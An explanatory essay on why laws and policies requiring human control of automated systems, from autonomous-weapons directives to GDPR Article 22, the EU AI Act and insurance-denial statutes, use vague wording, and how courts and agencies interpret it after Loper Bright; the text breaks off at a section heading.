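# Vague human-control standards in AI law: why they are written and how they are interpreted and enforced

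## What human-control standards say and what makes them vague

A human-control standard is a rule in law or an organisation's policy that requires a person to judge, control, oversee or take part in what an automated system does. Armed forces apply such standards to weapons that can pick their own targets. Legislatures and regulators apply them to software that scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates or advises an insurer not to pay for an operation. These standards share the idea that a machine should not settle certain matters alone. Drafters usually use open-ended words like "appropriate", "meaningful" or "effective", which leave someone else to work out how much human attention is enough.

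### Five wordings

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version, requires designers of autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further operator input. The glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "operating state" but not "appropriate levels" or "human judgment". Because the weapons can act alone after activation, all of the judgment may come beforehand, when a commander chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target.

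Diplomats in Geneva have argued over autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The best-known phrase in those talks is "meaningful human control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used in its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The draft under negotiation, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated the two phrases as interchangeable, on the ground that the description of the control matters more than its label. A working paper that a group of states submitted to the CCW (2025) noted "growing convergence"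 on the newer phrase. But delegates were still debating its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), so at least some of the convergence was only in wording.

European data protection law restricts decisions in which no person takes part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The scope of this right depends on what "solely" means. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains "automated" as processing without human intervention. But "intervention" is also unclear, since it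 could count a clerk who clicks "confirm" on every score without influencing any decision.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. This category includes many systems used in hiring and credit. The article lists in unusual detail what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But providers must make all of this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for when oversight is effective as an unsolved problem.

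California's health insurance law, *SB 1120* (2024), has the narrowest wording of the five. It bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide whether care is medically necessary.

| Wording | Which person | At what moment | With what information | With how much time | With what power to refuse |
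|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators | Open; may fall before activation | A readable interface and feedback on the system's status | Open | Procedures to switch functions off; a way to halt an attack under way, guaranteed only in operator-supervised weapons |
| "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | People in a responsible chain of command | The weapon's whole life cycle | Enough to anticipate the weapon's effects | Open | Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
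| "based solely on automated processing" | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| "effectively overseen" | Whoever has the task of oversight | While the system is in use | The system's capacities and limits, and help in reading its output | Open | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| Medical necessity decided "only by" a clinician | A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues | When the insurer decides on medical necessity | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | A maximum for the insurer, no minimum for the clinician | The clinician makes the determination |

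None of the standards sets a minimum time for human review. California gives the insurer at most five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. These limits protect patients from delay, but they don't stop a reviewer from clearing a file in ten seconds. The statute does require the reviewer to review and consider the patient's own circumstances, and a lawyer could argue that ten seconds is not considering. The lawyer can argue this only because the statute lists what the clinician must look at, and would have much less to argue from under the word "solely" alone.

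### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and delegation

Not all of these gaps are of the same kind, and they need different repairs.

"Appropriate" is a vague term because it has clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them. Almost anyone would agree that a commander who studies a target for a day and can call off the strike exercises an appropriate level of judgment, and that an operator who approves every target unseen does not. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes an imagined officer whose case is borderline. An ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94, based on sixteen hours of work by intelligence staff whom the officer has never met. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty of them. The officer approves, the strike goes well, and the officer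 thinks about it for six months. More facts would not settle whether this was an appropriate level of human judgment, because the reader already has the relevant ones and the question depends on where someone decides to draw the line.

A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) found that regulators, standards bodies and scholars often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. It proposes using "control" for action before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for work at the level of governance or after the event to detect and correct failures. Under that definition, a company with a duty of "human oversight" might comply by auditing last month's logs, whereas another common reading requires someone at a screen with a stop button. Drafters can resolve this ambiguity by choosing one meaning,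 as the AI Act partly does by tying oversight to the time a system is in use, but that doesn't make the word "effectively" any less vague.

A general term can cover many things and still be clear about each of them. Under Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), as enacted, an insurer's medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The act never mentions artificial intelligence, but "any other source" plainly includes a program, as well as a nurse or an outside consultant. The same sentence is vague where it requires the director to exercise "independent medical judgment".

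Legislators can leave a standard vague and delegate the power to clarify it, rather than define it themselves. The United Kingdom did this when it rewrote Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A minister may make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not meaningfully involve a person. Most human-control standards lack such a clause, and the same power then passes, less visibly, to courts, agencies or the regulated organisation.

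### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to decide that when a case arises. A human-control standard may contain both rules and standards in this sense. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that the two differ in when the law's content is decided, and that this difference can be analysed in terms of cost. Rules cost more to write because whoever writes them has to do the research and make the choices beforehand. Standards cost more to use because everyone who applies them, including the people trying to obey them, must work out what they require.

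A rule is cheaper overall than a standard when *n*(*s* − *r*) is greater than *D*, where *D* is the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* is the cost of applying the standard once, *r* is the cost of applying the rule once, and *n* is the number of times the question comes up. If the rule costs an extra million dollars to prepare and saves a hundred dollars at each use, it pays for itself after ten thousand uses. For a question that comes up twelve times, the standard is much cheaper. Variety among cases also favors a standard, because a ruling on one case is of little use for the next if the two have little in common. Kaplow also distinguished timing from complexity, since a rule can be intricate and a standard can be a single word.

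This explains the Pentagon's phrase fairly well, at least where the Pentagon's own reviewers apply it. New kinds of autonomous weapon come up for senior review one at a time, and a missile-defence battery has little in common with a swarm of drones. The Department of Defense wrote rules where it could, requiring named officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But those officials must verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the precise procedure still depends on the vague phrase. The burden Kaplow describes then falls on the officer in the ninety-second scenario, who has to work out what the standard requires because nobody did so beforehand, and has less time to do it than anyone else in the chain.

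Insurance fits Kaplow's account less well. Insurers make a very large number of decisions on medical necessity, which favours a rule, and the Arizona House's version of *House Bill 2175* contained one: "artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim" where medical judgment is involved. The enacted text replaced this ban with language about independent judgment. Kaplow's reasoning could still support the change, since patients differ and a flat ban ignores those differences. But legislators also replace precise wording with vague wording for reasons other than cost, including bargaining.

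A law can combine a standard with a rule, as SB 1120 does. It requires an insurer to decide "in a timely fashion appropriate for the nature of the enrollee's condition", which is a standard, and sets the five-day limit in the same sentence. The time allowed can therefore vary with the patient's condition, but only up to that limit. The EU AI Act does something similar for remote biometric identification. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control.

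### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and officials often describe a human as "in the loop" if they must approve each of a system's actions, and "on the loop" if they watch the system and can intervene. The Pentagon's definitions roughly follow this division. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own while an operator stands by to stop it. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", so that phrase alone does not require either arrangement.

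Neither position guarantees that the person affects the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines the person's role using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results. An emergency stop does not count, because it produces no result. The paper classifies arrangements by their number of real questions and uses a route planner as its example. With none, the person is doing "trivial monitoring", as when a driver gets a single route and can take it or ignore it. With exactly one, whose answer becomes the output, the arrangement is an "endpoint action", as when the driver chooses from several routes. With more than one, it is an "involved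 interaction", as when a driver begins with "I want to visit my sibling", answers questions about dates and luggage, and may end up taking a train.

By this measure, the role of an insurance reviewer who can only release or block a denial drafted by software is close to trivial monitoring, even though the reviewer would ordinarily be described as in the loop. The scheme counts the points at which a person could change the result, but a reviewer may have many such points and still lack the time, training or standing to use them. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which the person is there to tick a box, a "veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), make the opposite complaint: EU legislators expect one overseer to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. They call this almost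 superhuman, and a signed form can look the same whether the overseer's role was badly designed or impossible to perform.

### Who can enforce the words

The same phrase has different force in different documents. A statute binds everyone it covers, and the state can punish a breach. Under SB 1120, for example, California's regulator may penalize a health plan for each failure. In the United States and Britain, a "regulation" is usually a rule that an agency or minister makes under powers granted by a statute. An EU regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state. Some enacted provisions do not apply yet; Article 14 of the AI Act starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

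An internal directive is an order from an organisation to its own people. The Pentagon's directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and an outsider who thinks the Department has misread "appropriate" ordinarily cannot challenge that reading in court. A contract, by contrast, lets a supplier hold a government to the terms it has signed, but as a rule only the parties can enforce those terms, and they can also renegotiate them.

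The demand for "meaningful human control" has a great deal of diplomatic support, but there is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the CCW's members from opening negotiations on a binding text. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

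A standard's legal force determines who may complain, and to whom, but even a binding standard may not change how people at an insurer or a missile battery work. A company can put a licensed reviewer's name on every denial and go on denying the same claims at the same speed, and an army can certify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment without changing its design. Each case, from the Pentagon to the health insurers, therefore raises the factual question of whether the standard's wording changed what organisations did.

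## Why lawmakers choose vague words

Lawmakers may prefer a standard to a rule because it takes less work to draft, a reason Kaplow analysed. But they also leave terms vague when precision would take little extra work. Such vagueness is strategic if they could have been more precise but chose not to be because vagueness served a purpose. They may have disagreed with one another, lacked information, wanted to avoid blame, expected disobedience, or wanted to reassure the public.

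### Disagreement

People who disagree about what a law should require can often agree on a phrase, with each side keeping its own view of what the phrase implies. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", as one way that people with deep disagreements can still make a constitution.

A human-control standard can win votes in the same way. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Forty want to stop software from denying insurance claims, thirty-five want only a clinician's signature on each denial, and twenty-five want no law. If the first two groups reject each other's text, neither precise bill passes. A duty to exercise "independent medical judgment" could pass with seventy-five votes, because it might be interpreted as either a ban or a signature requirement.

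Both groups take a risk, since a court or an agency may later adopt the other's reading. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* likens this to a lottery. If a group would gain as much from its own reading as it would lose from the rival one, it should vote for the law only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. Both groups can't have a better than even chance, so either one is too optimistic or they gain something from passing any law at all. Naming an interpreter with known sympathies would prevent the bargain, because one group could then see that it would lose.

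Interviews with congressional staff, who do the actual drafting, fit this explanation. In *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) questioned sixteen counsels of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's professional drafting office, starting with their most recent bills. The drafters valued clarity, but under pressure of time and compromise they gave priority to "action and agreement". Eighteen people are too few to support firm conclusions about Congress. The committee is also unusual because nearly all its staff are lawyers, although one would expect lawyers to draft more precisely than other staff.

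For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman surveyed 137 congressional drafters from both parties and both chambers. Nearly all (99%) said that the need for consensus leads to ambiguity in statutes. Drafters also recognised the complexity of the subject (93%), lack of time (92%), a wish to delegate decisions to agencies (91%), and not knowing the best answer (77%) as causes. These percentages show how many drafters recognised each cause, not how often it operated, so they are a poor guide to which cause matters most. The survey did not define "ambiguity", and the drafters probably counted vague terms under it. Some provisions are vague because drafters lacked the time to finish them, not as a strategy.

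Legislators can strike such bargains partly because the burden of interpreting them falls on others. In *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, Robinson (2013) describes a "legislative market failure" in which Congress decides how clear a statute will be, while courts, litigants and private actors do much of the work of determining what it means.

### Uncertainty

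A legislature may also leave a term open so that someone who knows more can define it later. An agency with engineers on its staff can respond to a new product faster than a legislature can, but it may have different goals. The textbook chapter *Delegation* uses "bureaucratic drift" to mean the possibility that the resulting policy will not be what the legislature wanted. One can use a small model to work out when a legislature should accept that risk.

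In this model, the legislature's ideal outcome is 0 on a scale that might measure how much of a decision people leave to software. The actual outcome is *p* + *e*, where *p* is the policy someone sets and *e* is a shock the legislature can't foresee, such as how readily reviewers defer to a new system. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*R* and *R*. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so an outcome twice as far off is four times as bad.

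If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is *p* = 0. The outcome is then *e*, and the legislature's average loss is the average of *e*² over the range, which is *R*²/3. An agency can wait until it sees the shock. If it wants an outcome of *a*, it sets *p* = *a* − *e*, and the legislature loses *a*² however large the shock is. Delegation is therefore better for the legislature when *a*² is less than *R*²/3, that is, when *a* is less than about 0.58*R*.

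With *R* = 3, the rule produces a loss of 3. Delegating produces a loss of 1 if the agency is at *a* = 1 and 4 if it is at *a* = 2, so the legislature should delegate in the first case and write the rule in the second. If the technology became less predictable and *R* rose to 4, the rule's loss would rise to about 5.3, and delegating would be better even with the agency at *a* = 2.

The legislature can also delegate within limits. In this example the agency always wants to set *p* too high, so the useful limit is a ceiling, which is best set at *R* − *a*. The average loss then falls to *a*² − 2*a*³/(3*R*), provided that *a* is no greater than *R*. With *R* = 3 and *a* = 2, the ceiling is 1 and the loss is about 2.2, which is lower than under either the fixed rule or open delegation. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) finds that for choices on a single scale, a permitted range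 of this kind is still the best arrangement when the person delegating doesn't know the delegate's preferences and prepares for the worst case. California's five-day limit on insurers' decisions is an example of such a ceiling.

The effect of a vague standard depends largely on who interprets it. Senior reviewers at the Pentagon decide whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", and their goals are probably close to those of the Pentagon officials who wrote the phrase. An insurer that saves money by refusing claims has goals much further from those of a legislature that wants to protect patients. If the statute sets no minimum for human review, the insurer decides how much review to pay for.

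The model explains delegation better than it explains vagueness. A legislature can delegate in clear words, for example by telling a commissioner to set a minimum review time. Where the word is vague, there may be no hidden fact for the delegate to discover, as with the officer who had ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An agency might still draw the line more sensibly than a legislature because it sees more cases, but it would be making a value judgment as well as applying expertise.

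Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tested a similar theory on 257 major US laws from 1947 to the early 1990s. They scored each law by the share of its main provisions that gave the executive discretion, minus an amount for constraints on that discretion, of which they listed fourteen kinds. A law that delegated in half its provisions and had seven of the fourteen constraints would score 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. The average was 0.18. Congress gave more discretion on subjects that took up more committee hearings, a stand-in for complexity. It gave about 0.04 less when no single party controlled both chambers and the presidency. In the model's terms, delegation rose with *R* and fell with *a*.

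*Deliberate Discretion* (Huber and Shipan, 2002) measures how detailed a statute is by counting its words. It compares US state laws on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and also studies European labour laws. According to Adam R Brown's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of student notes on the book, legislatures left less discretion when they disagreed more with officials or had more capacity to write laws, and more when they had other ways of controlling officials. In presidential systems, conflict between the two chambers also led to more discretion, as the bargaining explanation would predict. But word counts are a rough measure for human-control standards, since a long provision like Article 14 of the EU AI Act can still depend on a vague word.

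### Blame

Delegation can also let lawmakers shift an unpopular choice to someone else. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. Morris Fiorina and other political scientists had already applied this reasoning to Congress, arguing that legislators who tell an agency to regulate can take credit for acting and blame the agency for the costs. A human-control standard offers a similar opportunity. If a patient dies after a reviewer approves an automated denial, legislators can say that they required a clinician's judgment and that the clinician failed to use it.

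Epstein and O'Halloran doubted that legislators delegate solely to avoid hard choices. Congress wrote detailed laws on contentious subjects such as taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, and twenty-five of the 257 laws gave the executive no discretion at all. But the laws that gave the most discretion tended to concern defence, the environment and health, where, according to the same article, legislators gain little from success and suffer for failure. Shifting blame would be most attractive under those conditions. The evidence therefore suggests that avoiding blame is not the only motive for delegating, though it may be one of several.

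Only 28% of the congressional drafters whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps on major policy questions, while 99% said so for the details of implementation. The drafters had a reason to give this answer, since it is more respectable for Congress to settle major questions itself. But if they were candid, vague human-control standards are harder to explain as routine delegation, because how much of a lethal or medical decision a person must make looks more like a major question than a detail.

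### Fear of defiance

A vague command makes disobedience harder to see. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why judges write vague rulings, even though earlier research had found that officials are less likely to implement them than clear ones. Judges depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. A clear ruling puts pressure on those officials, because outsiders can tell when they ignore it. But if officials are likely to ignore it anyway, clarity mainly exposes the court's weakness. A vague ruling hides the defiance, but the court gives up the pressure that a clear one would create.

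This explanation applies only partly to legislatures. A legislature can usually set penalties, cut budgets and amend the law, so it has less reason than a court to fear that an insurance company will openly ignore it. The explanation is more plausible when those who write the text have little power over those who must follow it, as when diplomats try to restrain a major military power. Vagueness can also backfire on legislatures, as it can on courts, because wording that hides disobedience from the public can also hide it from the lawmaker, who then doesn't learn that the text needs tightening.

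### Reassurance

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that some regulatory laws do more to calm the public than to change what companies do. In his account, when a large, poorly organised public worries about a threat, a statute promising fair or reasonable conduct offers symbolic reassurance, and public attention moves elsewhere. The regulated companies stay organised, keep bargaining with officials over what happens in practice, and get the tangible benefits.

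The phrase "human control" can reassure the public because it brings to mind an attentive person ready to switch the system off. Few of the people it reassures will ask how many files that person clears in an hour. Legislators may sincerely believe that the law works and never find out otherwise. A precise duty that nobody checks could reassure people just as well, but a vague one also makes it harder for critics to prove that the law has failed.

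A lawmaker who fears defiance wants people to obey but doubts that they will, while one who seeks reassurance can be satisfied whether or not they obey.

### Vague words as good drafting

Lawmakers might still write "appropriate" even if they had full information, agreed with each other and had nothing to hide. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that precise rules can be arbitrary too. A law that required ten minutes of human review for every insurance file would delay simple cases and allow a reviewer to spend only ten minutes on a 400-page record. Insurers could also design their systems around the ten-minute minimum, and keeping a file open on a screen for that long might be enough to comply.

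Waldron's *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* distinguishes words like "reasonable" and "excessive", which call for a value judgment, from words that are vague in the strict philosophical sense. On this view, using such value-laden words may show more respect for people's intelligence than writing a precise rule, since people must think about what matters in their situation to apply them. The argument is especially strong for human-control standards because their purpose is to make somebody think, and a checklist detailed enough to replace the reviewer's judgment would defeat that purpose.

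Waldron also gives the case against such words. The people who apply them to their own conduct may interpret them differently from the officials who later enforce them. An officer who sincerely considers ninety seconds appropriate cannot know whether an inquiry would agree. The defence of vague words also assumes that the reviewer has the time and standing to think. An employee with three hundred files to clear by evening has little chance to reflect on what is "appropriate", and a minimum time per file might do more for that employee's judgment than a word that leaves the time to their discretion.

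Some of the benefits attributed to vague words come from general ones, such as Arizona's "any other source". Lawmakers can often use a broad category to make a law outlast current technology and still say precisely what the human must do.

### What each explanation predicts

All five explanations face the same objection, that nobody can infer a motive from a text. Drafters may choose "appropriate" because they are divided, modest or cynical, and legislators may vote for it for different reasons. The word may not reflect a deliberate choice at all. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, their second article on the survey, Bressman and Gluck stressed how much personnel, structure and procedure drive the details of drafting.

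Later conduct can also mislead. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a similar difficulty in research on Congress and its agencies. If Congress rarely punishes an agency, Congress may have lost interest in its work, or the agency may fear punishment so much that it never does anything to provoke it.

The provisions around a vague word are better evidence of why lawmakers chose it, because a lawmaker who wants a term clarified needs different provisions from one who wants it left vague. In the table, "deadlines" means dates for settling what the term requires, not time limits on individual decisions.

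| Explanation | Named interpreter | Deadlines | Records | Penalties | Later clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | None, or one whose views neither side can predict | None | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | After one side wins a majority, or a court forces the issue |
| Uncertainty | An expert body with goals near the lawmaker's and power to make rules | A date for guidance or review | Detailed, and open to the interpreter | Yes, at least once the meaning is clear | Early and repeated, as cases accumulate |
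| Blame | Someone visibly separate from the lawmaker | Dates that bind the interpreter | Enough to show who decided | On whoever made the decision | From the interpreter, while the lawmaker stays out of it |
| Fear of defiance | None with power to declare a breach | None | None, or secret ones | None | Once obedience looks likely |
| Reassurance | A body with a title but little staff or power | Distant, with no consequence for missing them | Signatures and written policies | Severe on paper, seldom used | After a scandal revives public attention |

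The row on uncertainty follows from the model. An agency can correct for a shock only if it sees the shock, so a lawmaker who delegates for this reason should want records of what reviewers did and should give someone the power to act on them. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, calls the choice between an agency and the courts perhaps the most basic decision a legislature makes when it delegates interpretation. A lawmaker who wants expertise should rarely leave that choice to chance. This is consistent with Gluck and Bressman's survey, in which 88% of drafters said that an agency's power to make rules after public comment is always or often relevant to whether they mean the agency to fill gaps.

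A lawmaker who fears defiance can be expected to avoid inspections, deadlines and record-keeping requirements, because they would expose the breaches that the vague wording was meant to hide. A lawmaker who seeks reassurance can accept such requirements if they look impressive and cost little. Lawmakers who seek reassurance and lawmakers who are uncertain may therefore both require records, and the clearer difference is in what the records contain. A log of how long each reviewer spent and how often the reviewer overruled the software would help an agency learn, while a signature on a form would not show how carefully anyone had reviewed the decision.

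Lawmakers can use vague wording to shift blame only if someone separate from them interprets it. This explanation fits the Pentagon poorly because its own officials interpret the vague phrase it wrote, although senior leaders might still use the phrase to shift responsibility down to a commander.

Some of these features are too common to be strong evidence that the lawmaker wanted to know what happened. Of the 257 laws that Epstein and O'Halloran studied, 55% required agencies to report and half set a time limit on delegated authority. Only 7% provided for an outside body to review the agency's work, so such a provision is stronger evidence.

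*Legislating for Litigation*, which examined significant US regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, found that Congress wrote about twice as much detail into the parts that relied heavily on civil lawsuits for enforcement. Congress was also more likely to give agencies rulemaking power when it relied substantially on such suits. A heavy penalty for breaching a vague duty that nobody has the power to clarify would depart from that pattern and need an explanation.

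No single law can test these predictions. Huber and Shipan studied Michigan closely but declined to treat it as a test of their theory, because the state's institutions stayed constant during the period and they could not observe the effect of a change. Comparing several laws helps, but one law may still fit two rows of the table, and its supporters may have had both motives. A lack of guidance one year after a law takes effect is compatible with every explanation, but a lack of guidance after ten years, with thousands of decisions to learn from, is hard to reconcile with the explanation that lawmakers were only waiting for better information.

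## Who decides later what the words mean

A vague phrase gets much of its meaning after the law is enacted. An agency can write rules or publish guidance, and a court can decide what the phrase required in a particular dispute. In the European Union, a private standards body can turn the phrase into technical specifications. But the company or office that must obey the law has to decide how to comply before any of them acts, and its decision often stands because nobody reviews it.

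### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, US courts let federal agencies choose among reasonable readings of the statutes they administered. The doctrine came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The phrase could mean each polluting device in a plant or the plant as a whole, in which case a company could offset emissions from one device by cutting them at another. The Supreme Court first asked whether Congress had settled the question. It found that Congress had not, and accepted the agency's reading because it was permissible. Lawyers use the term "deference" when a court accepts a reading because the agency holds it.

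The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Owners of herring boats had challenged a federal rule that sometimes made them pay for the monitors they had to carry. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. It said that an unclear statute still has a best reading, and that a court must find it even if the agency's reading is also plausible.

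The majority made an exception that matters for human-control standards. It wrote that some statutes let an agency regulate within the limits of a term that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The best reading of such a statute may be that Congress gave the choice to the agency. A court then decides how far the agency's power extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly, but it does not substitute its own view of what is appropriate.

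The exception roughly follows the difference between ambiguity and vagueness. A judge can choose between the two meanings of an ambiguous term like "stationary source" by studying the rest of the statute, but cannot work out that way how many seconds of human review are "appropriate". Justice Kagan's dissent, reprinted in Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026), gives an example that is harder to classify. Congress ordered "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and Kagan thought that deciding how many aircraft this allowed was a policy choice Congress would want an agency to make. Under the majority's approach, a judge must first decide whether the phrase gives the agency that choice at all. Legislators who agree on a vague phrase because each side hopes to win later must now guess how judges will read it, as well as who will run the agency.

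### How courts have applied the exception

Judge William Smith upheld the herring rule in July 2025, when he reconsidered it without *Chevron* in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. The fisheries statute allows measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing a fishery, and Smith held that these words give the agency broad discretion. He also relied on more specific provisions, including a penalty for vessel owners who fail to pay for observers, so the case does not show that "appropriate" would have been enough alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) lists an appeal as pending.

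The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar result in September 2025 in a dispute over the pension debts of Yellow Corporation, a defunct trucking company. Congress had let the federal pension insurer put "reasonable conditions" on relief money for pension plans, and the court found that the insurer's rules fell within a "zone of reasonableness" (Batiste, *Yellow Corporation v. MFN Partners LP et al*). Yellow owed billions of dollars as a result, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal (Geoghegan, 2026, *Justices Won't Review Yellow Corp. Ch. 11 Pension Liabilities*).

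*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted 91 lower-court cases from the first fourteen months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them (57%), compared with a 77% success rate under *Chevron* in a 2017 study by Barnett and Walker. Agencies' success varied greatly with how the court resolved the question.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
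|---|---|---|
| Earlier precedent had already settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |

Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which they persuaded the court that they had discretion. But a judge who already finds a rule sensible may be more willing to see discretion in the statute, so that win rate does not measure the effect of the wording alone.

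Judges also disagree about which statutes qualify. In April 2026 Judge Bush of the Sixth Circuit argued that Congress must clearly connect the delegation to a specific term, and that a general power to make "necessary" rules is not enough (Walker and Corcoran, 2026, *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on 'Loper Bright'*). His argument did not affect the outcome, because precedent required the court to uphold the regulation. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) similarly proposes reserving the more lenient review for rules made at least partly under a specific grant of authority. Judges would use their own judgment on rules made under a general one. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule expects the exception to cover much more. According to *Delegated Discretion is the New Deference* in The Regulatory Review, he thinks a large but uncertain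 share of what courts once called deference will continue under the name of delegated discretion.

Who interprets a vague human-control standard depends largely on whom the statute addresses. Suppose one statute directs a regulator to require "appropriate" human review of automated denials, and another requires insurers to provide it but gives no agency power to make rules. The first resembles the Supreme Court's examples. The second gives no agency discretion, so a court would have to decide what is appropriate once somebody sued. *Loper Bright* also interprets a federal statute, whereas state courts follow their own law on deference to state agencies, and many American laws on automated decisions are state laws.

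### Guidance and an agency's reading of its own rules

Agencies often explain a vague term in guidance, which is quicker to issue than a rule but does not bind anyone. Courts may still find it persuasive. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights spent waiting to answer fire alarms. A federal official had published views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that such views deserve weight according to their thoroughness, reasoning and consistency over time. *Loper Bright* kept this approach, but the approach's practical effect is uncertain. Goodwin and Holm found that courts applied some part of *Skidmore* in 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose the best reading themselves. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same proportion as in the rest.

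An agency may also have to interpret a vague word in its own regulation. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned a Vietnam veteran whose claim for earlier disability benefits depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant". The Supreme Court preserved deference to an agency's reading of its own rules but narrowed it. A judge must first exhaust the usual tools of interpretation and find the rule genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment rather than a position adopted for the lawsuit. If a regulator required "meaningful human review" and first explained the phrase in a brief against an insurer, that explanation would probably fail the last condition. In January 2026, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, whose lawyers worked on *Loper Bright*, described this form of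 deference as perhaps "on life support".

### Disputes that never reach a ruling

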